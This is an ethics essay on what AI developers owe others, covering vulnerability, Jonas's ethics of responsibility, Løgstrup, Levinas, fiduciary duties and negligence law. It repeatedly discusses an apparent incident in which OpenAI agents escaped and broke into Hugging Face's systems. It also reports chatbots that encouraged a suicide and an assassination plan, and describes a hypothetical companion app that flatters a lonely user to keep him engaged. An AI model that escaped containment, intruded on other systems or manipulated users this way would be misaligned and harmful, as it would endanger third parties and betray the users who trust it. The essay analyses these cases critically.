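In negligence law, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, and courts may consider how vulnerable she was when deciding whether that duty existed. In *Against Vulnerability*, Beever (2023) argues that courts use vulnerability more often to narrow liability than to support it. He adds that where it does support liability, the defendant would have been liable anyway, and that a well-functioning legal system would have no use for the idea.

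If a court treats vulnerability as a condition for a duty, a defendant can avoid the duty by showing that the claimant could have looked after herself. OpenAI could argue, for example, that Hugging Face is a technology company and ought to know how to secure its own servers.

The legal scholar Stychin is more hopeful, arguing that vulnerability can help courts understand which relationships create a duty of care and can broaden our ideas about responsibility. But he is describing what courts could do with the concept, which does not refute Beever's claim about what they have mostly done. A better reply is that vulnerability may be enough to create a duty without being necessary for one. For example, burglars have a duty to stay out of a house even if it has excellent locks. Legislators who use the concept in an AI statute should therefore add protections for vulnerable people without making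 other people's protections depend on being vulnerable.

### Creating a dependence and finding one

Goodin holds that our duty to a vulnerable person does not depend on the history of the relationship. Sally may have made Mary vulnerable or found her that way, or Mary may have brought it on herself. In each case, Sally's responsibility depends on what Mary needs and what Sally can do about it. Kittay disagrees, and Rogers and colleagues side with her. They argue that how someone came to be vulnerable to us often affects whether it is fair to hold us responsible, and what kind of response is appropriate.

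Suppose a man pushes a child into a canal, and either he or a passing woman could rescue the child but would break an arm doing so. Goodin is right that the child needs help just as much whoever gives it, and that neither adult should wait to find out who pushed her. But the man must accept the broken arm, whereas we might forgive the woman for refusing. If she rescues the child, he owes her something for it.

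Ignoring who created a danger would also let the company responsible pass the cost on to others. If responsibility depended only on the ability to help, a developer whose agent had broken into a hospital's systems could leave most of the work to the hospital's cloud provider, which might be better placed to shut the agent out. Both should act, and the developer should pay. A company therefore has a stronger duty when it creates a vulnerability than when it finds one, which also explains why letting an agent loose on a hospital is worse than declining to look for flaws in the hospital's software.

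Many cases fall in between. One company may discover that lonely people have started confiding in a chatbot it built to help programmers. Another may have designed its chatbot to use endearments and to complain when the user stays away. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that designers violate norms of respect and honesty if their choices encourage over-reliance or emotional attachment and so lead to deception and manipulation. Both companies should take care of the users who now depend on them, but the one that cultivated the attachment owes its users more and would wrong them more by switching the chatbot off overnight.

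### Was Hugging Face vulnerable to OpenAI?

Hugging Face counts as vulnerable on Goodin's account, even though it did not depend on OpenAI to keep its servers running. The passages that *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes also cover harms that other people actively cause. Formosa reads Goodin more narrowly, as saying that we are vulnerable only to those we depend on for something, which would exclude Hugging Face.

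Before the agents escaped, Hugging Face was probably no more vulnerable to OpenAI than many other companies with servers on the internet. The natural duty not to endanger others already required OpenAI to contain its agents, and Goodin's principle adds little to that. But once the agents got in, Hugging Face could try to shut them out, while OpenAI could stop them at the source and had created the danger. OpenAI therefore had a special duty to stop the agents, help establish what they had reached and bear much of the cost. It owed this duty to Hugging Face and to the Modal customer whose application the agents had entered. An equally skilled company that had only noticed the attack would have owed them less.

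It is less clear whether OpenAI breached this special duty. OpenAI says it came forward the day after its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. If so, it told Hugging Face reasonably soon after it understood what had happened, though the agents had already done the damage. OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face earlier only if it had understood the signs it already had, so any earlier breach depends on whether it should have understood them.

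## Does power over others create duties by itself?

Goodin starts with the person who needs protection and looks for whoever can best provide it, whereas the twentieth-century European thinkers Hans Jonas, Knud Løgstrup and Emmanuel Levinas start with the person who has power. They hold that someone with power over another person's life or future is responsible for it, even if he agreed to nothing and gets nothing in return. If they are right, a developer would acquire duties just by gaining such power, and these could go well beyond not endangering people.

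### A longer reach

Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argues in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) that older ethics suited people who could do little lasting damage. He quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness but assumes that the plough never wears out the earth. Because people's actions towards one another mostly had effects that were nearby and soon, moral rules dealt with neighbours and contemporaries. Anyone of good will could know enough to follow these rules, and nobody blamed a careful person for what his act led to much later.

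In Jonas's view, modern technology changed this because its effects spread across the world, last for generations, accumulate and are often irreversible. They also alter the conditions in which later people act, so past experience becomes a poor guide. He argues that we became responsible for the whole biosphere once we could damage it, "because of our power over it".

Jonas derives from this a duty to know. Our knowledge should match the scale of what we can cause, and ignorance is no longer an excuse. But he concedes that a full match is impossible, since our ability to make things exceeds our ability to predict what they will do. The duty to know therefore includes a duty to recognise how much we don't know. For a developer, this would be an epistemic duty grounded in power. The more its models can do, the more it has to find out. Where it cannot find out what a model will do, it must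 not proceed as if the answer were reassuring, since it can decline to train the model.

Jonas's best-known book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, turns these thoughts into a principle. In Theis's formulation in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* (2019), we should act so that the effects of our behaviour are compatible with the permanence of "true life" on earth. Survival alone would not be enough, because Jonas also wants future people to be able to govern their own lives, as Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility*. A future in which machines kept everyone safe and fed but made all the decisions would violate the principle.

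Jonas thinks that an individual may sometimes have a right to commit suicide but that humanity never does. He adds that humanity's duty not to end itself is to "the idea of Man" and not to particular future individuals, so it is not a directed duty. It can therefore explain why a developer should take extra care to avoid a disaster that might kill everyone at once, while the natural duty not to endanger individuals could not explain this.

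### The newborn and the pebbles

According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, Jonas thought that scientific materialism had left human values without philosophical justification, and he tried to find one in nature. In Chernilo's reconstruction, his argument that humanity must go on existing begins with the fact that every organism works to stay alive, so its life has value for the organism itself. Jonas adds that a world containing purposes is better than a world without any. He concludes that such a world ought to continue, and that human beings must look after it because only they can.

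His model for this responsibility is a parent with a newborn. He writes that the baby's mere breathing creates an "ought" for the people around it to take care of it. The baby has made no agreement and can give nothing back, and most parents don't need a moral theory to care for it.

Philosophers since David Hume have doubted that facts alone can establish what anyone ought to do. Jonas offers the newborn as a counterexample and says that one counterexample is enough. But someone who sees a hungry baby and concludes that she should feed it also believes that babies' lives matter. Without that belief, the baby's hunger would not support her conclusion. Jonas's argument about organisms has a similar gap. A tapeworm also works to stay alive, but its host may still take medicine to kill it. The premise that having purposes is better than having none is a value judgement, and Jonas calls it an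 axiom. So he does not derive an "ought" from facts about living things alone.

Jonas's conclusion may still be right. We are surer that someone must feed the baby than of any theory about why, and few people would deny that the end of humanity would be terrible. But if so, power is only part of the ground. Jonas writes that the mere capacity for responsibility is sufficient for having it, yet a child on a beach has complete power over the pebbles and owes them nothing. He could answer that he meant power over living things, but then his argument depends on the value of those things as well. Where something valuable is at stake, power helps to explain who must protect it and how much they must do.

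The newborn is also a poor model for the public, because adults can object, vote and sue. A company that looked after them as a parent looks after an infant would be ignoring their views.

### When both forecasts are grim

*The Imperative of Responsibility* also contains a rule that, when forecasts conflict and humanity's future is at stake, we should give more weight to forecasts of disaster than of benefit. Jonas thinks people may gamble with what is theirs but not with everyone's existence. In a passage that Chernilo quotes, he points out that we cannot obtain future people's consent to their own nonexistence. He also thinks that threats teach us what we value. For example, someone who recoils from machines making all our decisions may realise for the first time how much she cares about making her own.

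The rule gives a clear answer when only one option could end in catastrophe. Suppose a company expects its next model to speed up cancer research, but its safety team sees a real chance that the model will escape control and cause human extinction. Jonas would tell the company to wait. Patients would die in the meantime, but cancer does not threaten humanity's existence. Chernilo objects more generally to sacrificing people alive today for future generations. He asks how much we may take from people who cannot lead a decent life now for the sake of people who do not exist yet, and finds that Jonas favours the future over the present.

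A developer might reply that not building the model could be catastrophic too. A more careless rival may build it instead, or humanity may need such models to survive an engineered plague. The rule then counts against both options, since either could lead to extinction. We could choose between them by asking which disaster is more likely, but then we would no longer need the rule.

Jonas's point about irreversible effects helps a little. A company that waits six months can usually still build its model, whereas a company that has released a dangerous model may be unable to recall it. This favours waiting, unless the rival needs only those six months, in which case the effects of delay would be irreversible too. The company also has a commercial interest in believing its forecast about the rival, so it should support that forecast with evidence as good as it demands from its safety team. These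 are sensible ways to decide, but they add a good deal to Jonas's rule, which by itself gives no guidance when both building and not building might end in extinction.

### Jonas's doubts about democracy

Since the effects of technology come from what many people do together, Jonas thought that morality would have to govern it through public policy. He doubted that democracies could do this. Chernilo reports that Jonas thought a technocratic government might be the lesser evil, because capitalism and party politics give people little reason to care about the distant future. Jonas saw the central planning of the socialist countries as a more efficient way to use scarce resources.

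Chernilo accepts that Jonas opposed openly authoritarian regimes, and calls what Jonas favoured a "benevolent technocracy". He still finds illiberal tendencies in Jonas's thinking, and has trouble reconciling them with the fact that Jonas left Germany because the Nazis were taking away the freedoms of Jews. He also thinks that Jonas was wrong about central planning and that Jonas's politics conflict with his ethics. If a life worthy of human beings requires self-government, a government that takes decisions away from people damages what it is supposed to preserve.

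That last criticism seems right, and it also applies to a developer that thinks its foresight entitles it to decide for everyone. A babysitter is responsible for the children but has no authority to choose their school. Similarly, power may give a company duties towards the public without giving it a right to rule. Whether others may force the company to perform those duties is a separate question.

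### A life in someone's hands

The Danish theologian Løgstrup found the same one-sided responsibility in ordinary conversation. The philosopher Stephen Darwall's review of two books, *Beyond the Ethical Demand (Book 1); and, Concern for the Other*, summarises the argument of Løgstrup's *The Ethical Demand* (1956). People naturally trust one another. A child who doubted everything adults told her could never learn to speak. But trust also makes us vulnerable, as when a woman shows a friend her first poem and he hurts her by glancing at his phone. In such moments, one has another's life "more-or-less in one's hands", a phrase of Løgstrup's that Martin (2017) quotes in *Løgstrup's Unfulfillable Demand*. Løgstrup infers that all relationships involve power.

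The ethical demand is to use this power for the other person's good. It is unspoken, because what she asks for may not be what would help her. She may ask the friend who reads the poem for praise when she needs to know that the last verse is weak. The demand contains no instructions, so he must work out what to do each time. Løgstrup also calls it unfulfillable, because it requires us to care about the other person spontaneously, and someone who acts only out of duty has already failed to meet it.

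Løgstrup denies that the person who trusts us has a right to make this demand. He argues that God gave us our lives and everything in them, so none of us owns anything that could be the basis of a claim on others, and the demand comes from God instead. Darwall objects that God's demands could bind us only if we already owed him gratitude or he already had authority over us. If we leave God out, we still need a reason why the psychological fact that people trust one another should create a duty.

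Darwall's other objection is that we can respect people without doing them good. If you ask me to light your cigarette, I may do it because you are entitled to run your own life, even though smoking harms you. He thinks morality rests on an authority all persons share to make claims on one another. His view is stronger than Løgstrup's here. If Løgstrup were right, a company could wrongly harm somebody who would have no standing to complain, and it would be allowed to override people's wishes whenever it judged this good for them.

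His description of trust remains useful without the theology. In one of his examples, two secret policemen, one brutal and one charming, question a woman about her husband. She knows that both want information, yet she has to keep stopping herself from talking to the charming one as she would to anyone else, because we naturally open up when we speak to someone. A chatbot that answers kindly may have the same effect on a user who knows it is a program, and the company that runs it then has power over someone who never decided to trust it. But most of the people a developer could harm do not confide in it, just as Hugging Face did not confide in OpenAI.

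### The third person

For the French philosopher Levinas, responsibility begins as soon as I encounter another person, before there is any trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas* explains that by the "face" he means the other person's expression, not features such as sex or ethnicity. The face commands me not to kill and calls on me to respond before I have time to reflect. This responsibility is asymmetrical, because it falls on me whether or not the other person would take responsibility for me. In a passage reproduced by Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, Levinas recalls a Dostoyevsky character who says that we are all guilty for everyone, "and I more than all others". Levinas says that if there were only one other person in the world, he would have nothing but obligations.

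But there is always a third person. Suppose an engineer meets a mother whose son hurt himself after months of talking to the company's chatbot. The engineer wants to do whatever she can for the mother, including switching off the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Then she hears from a man with early dementia who relies on that memory to get through his day. Each seemed to have an unlimited claim on her, but she cannot give both of them everything, so she has to compare the two people and decide what would be fair. For Levinas, this requires justice, and justice needs laws and institutions. Justice also protects the engineer, since without it, he says, her responsibility would have no limit.

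Levinas says much less about how to make the comparison. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), he raises the question of justice but then turns to the family instead of the state. The philosopher Gillian Rose objected in 1992 that he had left out the social and political steps between a single face and the whole of humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that her objection may be misguided, since those steps would ultimately serve the state, and Levinas doubted that politics left to itself could stay ethical for long. His doubt is a good reason to watch institutions, but it does not help the engineer decide what to do about the chatbot's memory.

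### Millions of strangers

A demand that arises face to face can bind a company towards millions of strangers only if the meeting reveals a duty that already existed. If the meeting created the duty, a developer would owe nothing to people it never meets, and could avoid new duties by handling every complaint through an online form. A duty that existed before the meeting must be grounded in something about the strangers, such as the fact that they can suffer and die.

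Levinas seems closer to the second view, since he writes that all of humanity looks at me through the other person's eyes. On this reading, he adds little to an account of what grounds the natural duty. But he helps explain how people come to feel bound by it, and why they may stop feeling bound in a company whose staff never see anyone they have harmed. Such a company could have its engineers talk to some of these people before they decide what to release.

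Even if a company can have duties of its own, it could not follow Løgstrup or Levinas exactly. It does not feel spontaneous concern, and it cannot approach each conversation afresh because it has to write its rules in advance for millions of conversations that no employee will read. Its staff can respond to the people they meet, but they can help everyone else only by putting what they learn into those rules.

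Jonas avoids this difficulty because his argument does not depend on meeting anyone. It has the opposite weakness, because he is concerned with what humanity does collectively, and it is hard to say from that how much any one company must do. His principle about humanity's survival has little bearing on the Hugging Face break-in, which did not threaten that survival. The duty to know that he proposes is more relevant. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand what the agents had been doing, which is a weak excuse for a company that was running them to learn what they could do. If the duty to find out grows with power, OpenAI should have taken the outage as evidence of how little it knew and looked into the agents' behaviour before resuming the evaluations.

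## What do developers owe users who rely on their systems?

A fiduciary duty is a duty to act in someone else's interest, held by a person who has undertaken to exercise judgment on their behalf. Suppose a woman leaves her savings in trust for her ten-year-old nephew. The trustee decides how to invest the money, and the boy can neither check her decisions nor replace her. She must therefore invest for his benefit and not let her own interests influence her. A car dealer has no such duty. He must not lie about the car, but he may try to get the best price for it. *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Sitkoff, 2014) explains that each party to an ordinary deal may serve himself, while the law requires a fiduciary to serve the other party because she could so easily abuse her position.

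Doctors are fiduciaries of their patients. A doctor wrongs her patient if she chooses a drug because its manufacturer pays her, even if the drug is safe and works. The natural duty not to endanger people cannot explain why this is wrong, since she did not endanger him. So if developers are fiduciaries of their users, they owe users more than safety.

### How a company could become a fiduciary

The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that many developers are already in this position. He points out that after people start using an AI assistant, the company still decides how it talks, what it remembers and when it interrupts a conversation that seems to be harming someone. Those decisions affect users' mental health, judgment and how they spend their time.

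Users of an AI assistant can do little to protect themselves from the company that develops it. They cannot see the training data or the company's tests, so they cannot tell whether the company trained the assistant to help them or to keep them talking. They can change the settings, hold back personal details or leave, but none of this protects them from a decision the company makes for its own reasons. They also rely on the assistant more the longer they use it. A man who has spent a year telling it about his debts and his children would find it hard to start again with another.

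A fiduciary must have undertaken to act in another person's interest; control, vulnerability and reliance are not enough. Lange points out that an employer controls much that matters to an employee but is not thereby her fiduciary. A trustee gives the undertaking by taking on a recognised legal role. Other people become fiduciaries by leading someone to expect that they will act in her interest, when she reasonably relies on this.

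Lange thinks developers become fiduciaries in this second way, through the design of their products. An assistant built for advice or companionship is attentive and sounds concerned about the user because the company designed it that way. Lange counts this as an undertaking by the company. He adds that fiduciary law typically treats such undertakings as binding even when a written contract denies them.

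On Goodin's view, a client's vulnerability would be enough to explain the duty. Lange's view is narrower and gives more plausible results. A company that finds lonely people confiding in its chatbot for programmers has not invited them to rely on it for comfort, but it does invite them if it then gives the chatbot a warmer voice to keep them. The duty also does not seem to depend on a law of trusts. A neighbour who offers to look after an old man's savings and puts them into her own café wrongs him whether or not any court would say so.

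Lange treats fiduciary status as all or nothing. Whether a company has it depends on what the assistant is for, how much users confide in it and how long the company expects them to keep using it. Once a company has it, all the duties Lange describes apply, though the maker of a companion app must do more to fulfil them than the maker of an office tool. He thinks a company easily qualifies when someone has customised its general-purpose assistant and used it for months. Someone who asks an unfamiliar chatbot a single question about their chest pain may fall outside the account, even though their life depends on the answer. But their complaint about a bad answer would be that it endangered them, which the natural duty already covers.

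### Loyalty, care, candour and good faith

Suppose Tom, who lives alone after a divorce, pays for a companion app and talks every evening to a character called June. The company trains June to keep users in the app for as long as possible. When Tom calls his sister selfish, June agrees, because agreement keeps him talking. June often promises that she will always be there for him. Then the company replaces the model behind June without telling anyone, and she becomes brisk and no longer remembers the divorce.

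Lange derives four duties from the fiduciary relationship and pairs each with a risk to users and a set of measures.

| Duty | Risk to the user | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The assistant steers him towards staying in the app, whether or not that is good for him | Separate the staff who answer for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour; have independent reviewers examine its training; record the reasons for decisions and who answers for them |
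| Care | Harm builds up too slowly for him to notice | Look for harmful patterns across many users, including slow ones; decide in advance how to respond; let outsiders check the monitoring and any claim that more would cost too much |
| Candour | He invests in a relationship that the company has misrepresented, or that it later changes without telling him | Let the assistant express only commitments the company can keep; announce changes early and give reasons; let users keep their history and give them time to leave |
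| Good faith | He returns to an assistant that the company has changed for reasons he never authorised | Review major changes against what users signed up for; offer a setting where possible; involve users where feasible; keep a record of the reasons |

The company profits if Tom stays in the app, and it controls what June tells him. Lange calls this a conflict of interest and holds that if the company acts under it, it breaches its duty of loyalty even if Tom is not harmed. A trustee who invests the boy's money in her own business wrongs him even if the business does well, because he had a right to a decision made for his sake.

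Loyalty allows a company to profit, and training June on evidence that users are better off creates no conflict of interest. User satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for that evidence, so relying on them may show a lack of care. Relying on them becomes disloyal if the company knows they are misleading but keeps using them because a correction would reduce engagement. If the company trains June on how long users spend in the app or whether they renew, it is directly training June to serve the company's own interest.

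A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if she can. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect her judgment, and if she can't do that either, she must stop the activity. The measures in the table only neutralise the conflict. Lange thinks neutralising a conflict is harder for AI companies than for financial advisers, because an adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas June's training rewards the behaviour that makes the company money. If the company can't keep its interest in engagement out of June's training, it has to stop training June in this way.

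Over a year of evenings with June, Tom may stop calling his sister and then his friends, though no single evening looks alarming. The company can see such a pattern across thousands of users even when none of them can see it in themselves. Lange infers that care includes a duty to know about such harms, but he notes that a company that watches its users this closely also gains more power over them.

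June's promise always to be there was misleading from the start, because the company had kept the power to change or discontinue the character. The company again failed to be candid when it replaced the model without notice. Lange cites a study by De Freitas and colleagues of an undisclosed update to Replika, a real companion app. After the update, the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose roughly fivefold. This suggests that the change upset many users, though it does not show how many were harmed. The company also could not excuse June's flattery by warning Tom about it when he signed up, because people forget such warnings or assume that the compliment they have just received is the exception.

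Now suppose the company does announce its update, which will make June challenge users more often. The company thinks this is better for them and expects to lose money from it. It has been loyal and candid, and it has no evidence of a harmful pattern that its duty of care would require it to address. Lange still finds a breach of good faith, because Tom never authorised the company to decide how he ought to use June. Lange compares the company to a trustee who invests competently but chooses investments to suit her own ideology. He allows changes that the law requires or that protect other people, provided this is the company's real reason for making them.

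Good faith is the least convincing of the four duties. If the company has trained June to flatter Tom, loyalty requires it to undo that training, and Tom may well feel that the company has taken away the June he signed up for. Lange would permit the change if monitoring had revealed a harmful pattern. But someone has to judge whether June is harming Tom or he simply enjoys agreement, which partly depends on what is good for him. Lange concedes that developers have to make such judgments and suggests that independent reviewers check them. Requiring the company to offer users a choice wherever that is safe seems more reasonable than giving users something close to a veto.

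### Information fiduciaries

The idea that technology companies are fiduciaries predates today's chatbots. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy traces it to the legal scholar Ian Kerr, who suggested in 2001 that some internet service providers were fiduciaries of their users. Another legal scholar, Jack Balkin, made the idea influential. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) observed that clients have to trust doctors and lawyers because they depend on their expertise and cannot monitor them, and that online services also encourage trust while keeping their operations secret. He concluded that many of these services are "information fiduciaries", with special duties concerning what they learn about their users, though perhaps more limited ones than a doctor's. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, Balkin (2020) listed these duties as confidentiality, care and loyalty,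 and wanted the law to impose them on anyone with whom a company shares the data.

Others have applied the idea to AI. *AI loyalty* (2020) suggested that an AI system could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. But the company behind it has its own interests. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that an agent that pursues no interest of its own may still use a user's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes a fiduciary standard for conversational AI, partly because its human-like design leads people to treat it as a trusted adviser. Lange places the duties on the developer, so he does not have to claim that software can be loyal.

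The best-known objection comes from Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. According to the summary in Tuch (2021), *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, they argue that Facebook earns more when users find the site addictive, so serving users better would cost its shareholders money. But Delaware law, under which Facebook is incorporated, already requires directors to act in shareholders' interests, so directors would have to breach that duty to fulfil a new duty to users. Khan and Pozen doubt that the duty to users would still be fiduciary in any meaningful sense if it gave way whenever it seriously threatened profits.

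Tuch replies that the two duties fall on different parties. Directors owe theirs to the corporation and its shareholders, whereas Balkin's proposal would bind the corporation itself. This arrangement is already common in finance, where firms such as Goldman Sachs and BlackRock act as fiduciaries for customers while their directors owe duties to shareholders. The duties are compatible because Delaware law requires directors to keep the company within the law, even if they think breaking it would be more profitable. In a shorter version of the argument, Tuch adds that a company's temptation to serve itself at its customers' expense is often the reason for making it a fiduciary.

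Tuch's reply works for duties that the law imposes. Lange's duties are moral, and where no law recognises them, directors cannot tell shareholders that they had no choice. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* noted during the debate over Balkin's proposal that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, and valued the idea mainly as a model for legislation. But directors' duties to shareholders do not cancel what the company owes its users. If Ana has promised to repay Ben, promising her brother to spend as little as possible does not release her from that debt. Likewise, investors may expect directors to seek profits only in ways that do not wrong anyone. Directors under pressure from investors may still neglect a duty that nobody enforces.

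Existing corporate law may offer some help. In *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue that Delaware directors must already keep the company's use of personal data from exposing the company to foreseeable legal trouble. However, directors owe this duty to the company, so if they ignored it and the company misused Tom's conversations, they would not, on this argument, have breached a duty to Tom.

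In *Symposium*, a law-blog summary of their article, Khan and Pozen also deny that Facebook resembles a doctor. They argue that it provides a communications network rather than expert judgment, and that users could have the network without giving up so much personal data. This objection is weaker against an AI assistant, which gives people individual advice and often needs details of their circumstances to do it well. Khan and Pozen also stress that only advertisers pay Facebook. Tom pays for June himself, which gives June's developer more reason to please him, though it also profits if he cannot bring himself to leave.

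They also worry that talk of loyalty will distract legislators from the market power of the largest companies. Balkin agrees that fiduciary duties cannot replace competition law, and Lange sees his proposal as a complement to regulation. This seems right, because if Tom has no decent alternative to the app, the company's loyalty will improve how it treats him but will not give him an alternative.

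### Can the terms of service cancel the duty?

Suppose Tom accepted terms stating that the company has no duty to act in his interest. Easterbrook and Fischel (1993), in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty*, are the best-known defenders of the contractarian view, on which fiduciary duties are only default contract terms, the ones the parties would have agreed on if they had bargained over the matter. Truth on the Market's *Scrapping the Notion of Fiduciary Duties Owed to Shareholders* (2007) explains the reasoning in the case of company managers. Nobody can foresee every decision a manager will face, and writing a rule for each would cost too much, so the law fills the gaps with general duties of diligence and loyalty. If fiduciary duties only fill gaps, the company has no fiduciary duty to act in Tom's interest, because the terms he accepted already rule it out.

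Sitkoff points out that the contractarian view has trouble explaining why fiduciary law has a core that nobody can waive. The parties may adjust the details, but the fiduciary must still act in good faith and in the other person's best interests. He thinks this core protects people within the relationship and shows outsiders what kind of relationship it is. Lange takes no side on the contractarian view and claims only that the company owes more than the terms the parties actually agreed on.

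Even a contractarian has to ask what Tom would have agreed to if he had understood how the company trains June, his AI companion. He would hardly have paid for a companion that encourages his quarrel with his sister to keep him subscribed. He might have accepted a free one that showed him advertisements. A company that does not want fiduciary duties can sell a tool that is not presented as a friend. It should not be able to design June to win Tom's trust and then disclaim those duties in terms he will probably never read.

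### When a conversation ends in harm

A company can breach Lange's duties without harming anyone, but Voinea, Register and colleagues begin *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) with cases in which people were harmed or nearly harmed. A Belgian man killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. Another man tried to reach Queen Elizabeth to assassinate her, a plan his AI companion had encouraged. Voinea and colleagues compare chatbots with fiction to examine whether the companies behind such chatbots are responsible.

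On one view, someone who talks to a chatbot is usually playing a game of make-believe. Like a novel's reader, they know the character is not real but are moved anyway. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, in which the hero kills himself, suicides among young men reportedly rose. Unlike a novel's author, the makers of a video game can still change it after release.

Chatbot companies control less of the story than game makers do, because users write half of it. But the companies choose the chatbot's initial personality, can put topics off limits, and can monitor conversations and update the system. Voinea and colleagues conclude that these companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms even though they cannot control every output. Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, has shown how much control a company can retain. According to Psychiatric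 Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), it limited users under 18 to two hours a day and banned open-ended chats for them soon after the mother of a 14-year-old who had died sued it.

A company's ability to control its system after release cannot be the only ground of its responsibility. A bookshop can stop selling a novel at any time, but that alone does not make it responsible for what a reader does. The company's responsibility also depends on the danger to users or the trust that it invited. Control matters because a company that can detect that its chatbot is encouraging suicide, and can change the chatbot, cannot excuse itself by saying that it was unable to act.

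The comparison with fiction also creates a difficulty for Lange. An actor who swears eternal love on stage has promised the audience nothing, and Character.AI tells users that everything its characters say is made up. If Tom knows that June is fictional, June's promises may not count as promises by anyone. But he can still rely on the company not to use the character against him, just as a theatre audience relies on the exits being unlocked. Voinea and colleagues also argue that companies design chatbots to blur the boundary between fiction and reality. A company that does this cannot rely on a disclaimer to determine what users may reasonably believe.

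### People who never used the system

A company owes fiduciary duties only to people whose trust it has invited. Lange limits his account further, to assistants that a company hosts and that people choose to use over a long period. He leaves open what developers owe to people who download a model and run it themselves, or to people whose employers require them to use an assistant. If one company trains a model and another runs the app, each has the duties that go with the decisions it controls.

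A chatbot encouraged a user who wanted to assassinate Queen Elizabeth. She was not a user herself, so loyalty to users could not explain why the company ought to have protected her. Lange allows developers to change an assistant to protect third parties but does not require it, so the duty to protect them must have another ground. The obvious candidate is the natural duty not to endanger people.

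Hugging Face was also outside any fiduciary relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI had not invited anyone to trust the unreleased model behind most of the break-in. Even if Hugging Face's staff used ChatGPT every day, OpenAI would at most owe them loyalty and candor as ChatGPT users. Any stranger could make the same complaint about the break-in, and fiduciary theory adds nothing to it.

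## Do the duties come from laws, roles and institutions?

The institutional account, which traces developers' duties to laws, roles and recognised practices, has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, developers have no special duties until an institution creates them. They must avoid endangering strangers, as everyone must, but they need not publish their safety plans or admit auditors unless a law or recognised practice requires it. On the weak version, developers already have some special duties, but these are too vague to follow or check until institutions make them definite. If an AI agent escapes in a country with no reporting law, the strong version implies that its developer has no special duty to tell anyone. On the weak version, the developer could still owe somebody a warning, though nobody has settled whom it must warn or how soon.

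### Roles and forums

A ship's captain must look after the passengers because he is the captain. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1968), in *Punishment and Responsibility*, calls this role-responsibility. Someone who holds a distinctive place in an organisation has the duties attached to it, whether these protect other people or serve the organisation's aims. Hart also counts informal roles, such as those of two friends who go climbing and agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. He calls a duty a responsibility only if it needs care and attention over some time. Keeping the camp tidy for a general's visit is therefore a soldier's responsibility, but picking up a single piece of paper is only a duty.

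Hart was mainly describing how people use a word. Michael Hardimon's *Role Obligations* (1994) makes the stronger claim that institutional roles can be a source of moral requirements. The role's function determines what is required, and the role itself gives the requirement its force. A judge must hear both sides because that is part of judging, and she needs no argument about how vulnerable the parties are. People choose some roles, such as judge, and are born into others, such as daughter or citizen. Hardimon thinks that roles we did not choose bind us only if we would accept them on reflection.

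"Frontier developer" is probably not a role of this kind. Doctors have a shared training, a licence and a widely understood function, but companies that train large models have none of these. People disagree about whether such a company's function is to sell a product, advance science or protect the public from worse developers. A role may be forming, since California and New York now define "frontier developer" in law and New York is setting up a register of the largest ones. So far, though, calling it a role adds no duties beyond those in the statutes.

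Institutions also decide who may judge a developer's conduct. The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister is accountable to parliament in this sense, but OpenAI was hardly accountable to the outside investigators who examined the Hugging Face break-in. Although they published their findings, and bad publicity can be a consequence, OpenAI set the terms of their work.

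A forum also needs a standard to judge by. Parliament can censure a minister for wasting public money because ministers already have a duty not to waste it. Having to answer to parliament gives the minister a further duty to explain the spending, but it does not create the duty not to waste money. Bovens's account therefore explains what it is to hold a developer to its duties, but not what those duties are.

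### What negligence law requires

Tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully harm them, already covers AI companies, even where no legislature has passed an AI statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that in the United States everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. A developer owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. A contract can sometimes limit the duty but does not create it, so a developer can owe it even to a hospital it has never dealt with.

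Someone who sues a developer for negligence must show that it owed her a duty of care and breached that duty by taking less care than was reasonable. To decide what was reasonable, judges and juries consider earlier cases, expert opinion and what other companies in the industry do. She must also show that the breach caused her injury and that the injury was foreseeable. Causation can be the hardest part to prove. If a thief uses a chatbot to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's.

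In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan mostly defends negligence, which many legal scholars would replace with stricter rules for AI. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Since it would pay for the harm but collect only part of the benefit, it might withhold models that do more good than harm. Product liability mainly covers things that companies sell, so it would miss a model that escapes from a laboratory, while negligence covers both cases.

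But negligence law protects people's bodies and property much better than their money, feelings or freedom. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an AI agent to keep her online shop profitable, and it defrauds a customer. Even if the developer tested the agent carelessly, the customer normally cannot recover his money from the developer, because there is no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and chatters about the markets. If someone buys shares because of what the parrot said, the trader owes her nothing, and judges have no basis in existing doctrine for treating the developer differently.

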